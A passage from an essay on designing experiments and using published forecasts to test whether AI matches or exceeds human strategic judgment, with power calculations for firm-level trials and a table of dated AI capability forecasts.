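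Companies already run similar trials on short tasks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one at Alibaba in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in one randomly chosen group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while the others handled every chat themselves. This design can show whether AI improves on people working alone, but it would need another group of chats that the AI handled without a supervisor to show what the workers contribute.

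The Alibaba trial also ended after 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all its workers the next day. That left no comparison group for measuring slower effects, such as whether customers came back. A trial of strategy would have to keep its groups separate until the results were known, even if one group seemed to be doing better early on.

Overrides may also become more or less useful as executives get used to the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which makes recommendations for trials of this kind, looks at how many decisions each person made as well as the total. A trial in which a few experienced executives made 940 decisions would measure something different from one in which 940 newcomers each made one.

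Testing comparative advantage requires another experiment, because it depends on what else people could do with their time. A company with 200 product teams and plenty of cheap computing power could pick half the teams at random, have their managers leave the planning to AI, and let the managers spend that time with customers. If those teams did better than the others over the next few years, people's time at that company would be worth more outside planning, even if the managers were better planners than the AI.

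### Why comparing firms is slow

A contest between whole firms would answer Barak and Edelman's question most directly, but it would take the longest. Suppose researchers randomly assign new firms to human or AI leadership, and yearly returns vary between firms with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the true difference between the groups is d points, the number of firms needed in each group for 80% power is

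n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(40/d)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 5 points, a one-year trial needs about 1,000 firms in each group. Averaging over five years cuts this to about 200, if each firm's good and bad years are independent.

A firm's returns in different years usually aren't independent, since a shop in a bad location is there every year. If the correlation between any two years of a firm's returns is 0.3, the five-year trial needs about 440 firms in each group.

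| True difference in yearly return | Firms per group, one year | Five independent years | Five years with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,300 | 1,260 | 2,760 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 200 | 440 |
| 10 points | 250 | 50 | 110 |
| 20 points | 63 | 13 | 28 |

A trial on this scale is difficult but possible. The Kenyan trial of AI advice enrolled 640 business owners. If returns varied as assumed here, a five-year trial of that size could detect a difference of about 4 points if each year's returns were independent, or about 6 given the correlation between years.

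The trial would be harder still if all the AI-led firms used one model, because they would share its mistakes. If this gave their results a correlation of even 0.05, after accounting for booms and slumps that affect every firm, 1,000 of them would provide about as much information as 20 independent firms. The trial would need many different AI systems, but there are only a handful of leading developers.

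A small trial that found no difference would not confirm Barak and Edelman's view either. With 50 firms in each group and one year of returns, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a 15-point lead for AI. To support near parity, a trial has to be large enough to rule out the differences that matter.

Matched investment funds would be easier to compare, because two funds in the same market share most of their ups and downs. Suppose the yearly returns of a human-run fund and an AI-run one differ by 2 percentage points on average, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 196 years with one pair of funds, but about ten years with 20 independent pairs. The managers would have to hold each investment for several years, or the comparison would test only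 short-term judgment.

### Research agendas scored years later

People and AI could also write research agendas for the same field. An editor would rewrite the agendas in one style to hide who wrote them, and the organisers would assign them at random to teams with equal budgets. Independent reviewers could then rank the results after three years and again after six. Counting citations would be easier but would favour fashionable topics.

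In the TASTE test of research judgment, Anthropic had to use experts' preferences as the right answers. If a funder paid for both proposals in some of the test's pairs, including pairs on which the experts disagreed, it could find out whether the experts or the models had picked the better one.

AI may already have caught up with humans on questions that can be settled quickly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. However, the tasks had verifiable answers, so the results are weak evidence about questions that take longer to settle.

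### Results that look decisive but aren't

Longer time horizons on software may not settle the question, because agents might complete long projects by splitting them into short tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that a one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long project nearly always splits into parts. She suspects that many big software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some agents planning and handing out pieces to others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Even if it does work, it wouldn't show that agents can judge a ten-year strategic plan, because a board can't test such a plan piece by piece.

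The success or failure of one AI-run company would prove little. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying money that much is at most about one in 57,000, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if we had chosen the trader in advance. But if 100,000 people tried, one or two might succeed by luck, and those are the ones we would hear about. Even if the result did reflect skill, seven months of bets would show only short-range skill.

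Early standings can mislead too. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still above it in April, after more questions had resolved.

Boards' choices between human and AI chief executives are weak evidence of which has better strategic judgment. A board may keep a human because the law requires human directors or because lenders distrust machines, and it may switch to an AI to save money or to copy a rival.

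### Forecasts that will soon come due

Several published forecasts can be checked long before a five-year trial could finish. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute projected when AI would match superforecasters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) give the AI Futures Project's expectations from August and November.

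| Forecast | Expected date | Version it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Late 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) | Absolute edge, at short range |
| Software time horizon above 100 hours (Cotra) | End of 2026 | None directly |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Mid-2027, at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* | Comparative advantage |
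| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Likely during 2027 | Absolute edge, in research as a whole |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Absolute edge, including strategy |
| Automated AI researcher under human supervision (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Added value, if OpenAI publishes the effect of overrides |

The institute's projection has probably come true, since the institute judged in July 2026 that AI had likely reached parity. Cotra guessed too low and then too high. In January, her median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and in March she raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours.

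Automated Coder is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching it could strengthen people's comparative advantage in strategy if AI's lead in engineering has grown faster than its lead in strategy.

A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose to have working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could have such an AI and still gain from having people. Suppose AI alone produced 100 units of research, the best people alone 60, and the two together 110. The forecast would have come true, but people would still add 10 units. The AI might also reach 100 by running far more experiments than people could, despite choosing them less well.

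The forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything comes closest to a test of strategy. But nobody could confirm before 2028 that an AI made better ten-year plans, so the forecasters would have to judge its planning by evidence available sooner.

These dates also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and his co-authors all expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. They calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments imposed one, a missed date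 would not test the forecasts.

OpenAI's target describes an automated researcher working under human supervision, so meeting it would still leave people in charge. AI companies also tend to meet their targets late. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. OpenAI restated its goal in September 2026, 18 months before the deadline. If the goal also took one to three times as long as expected, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.
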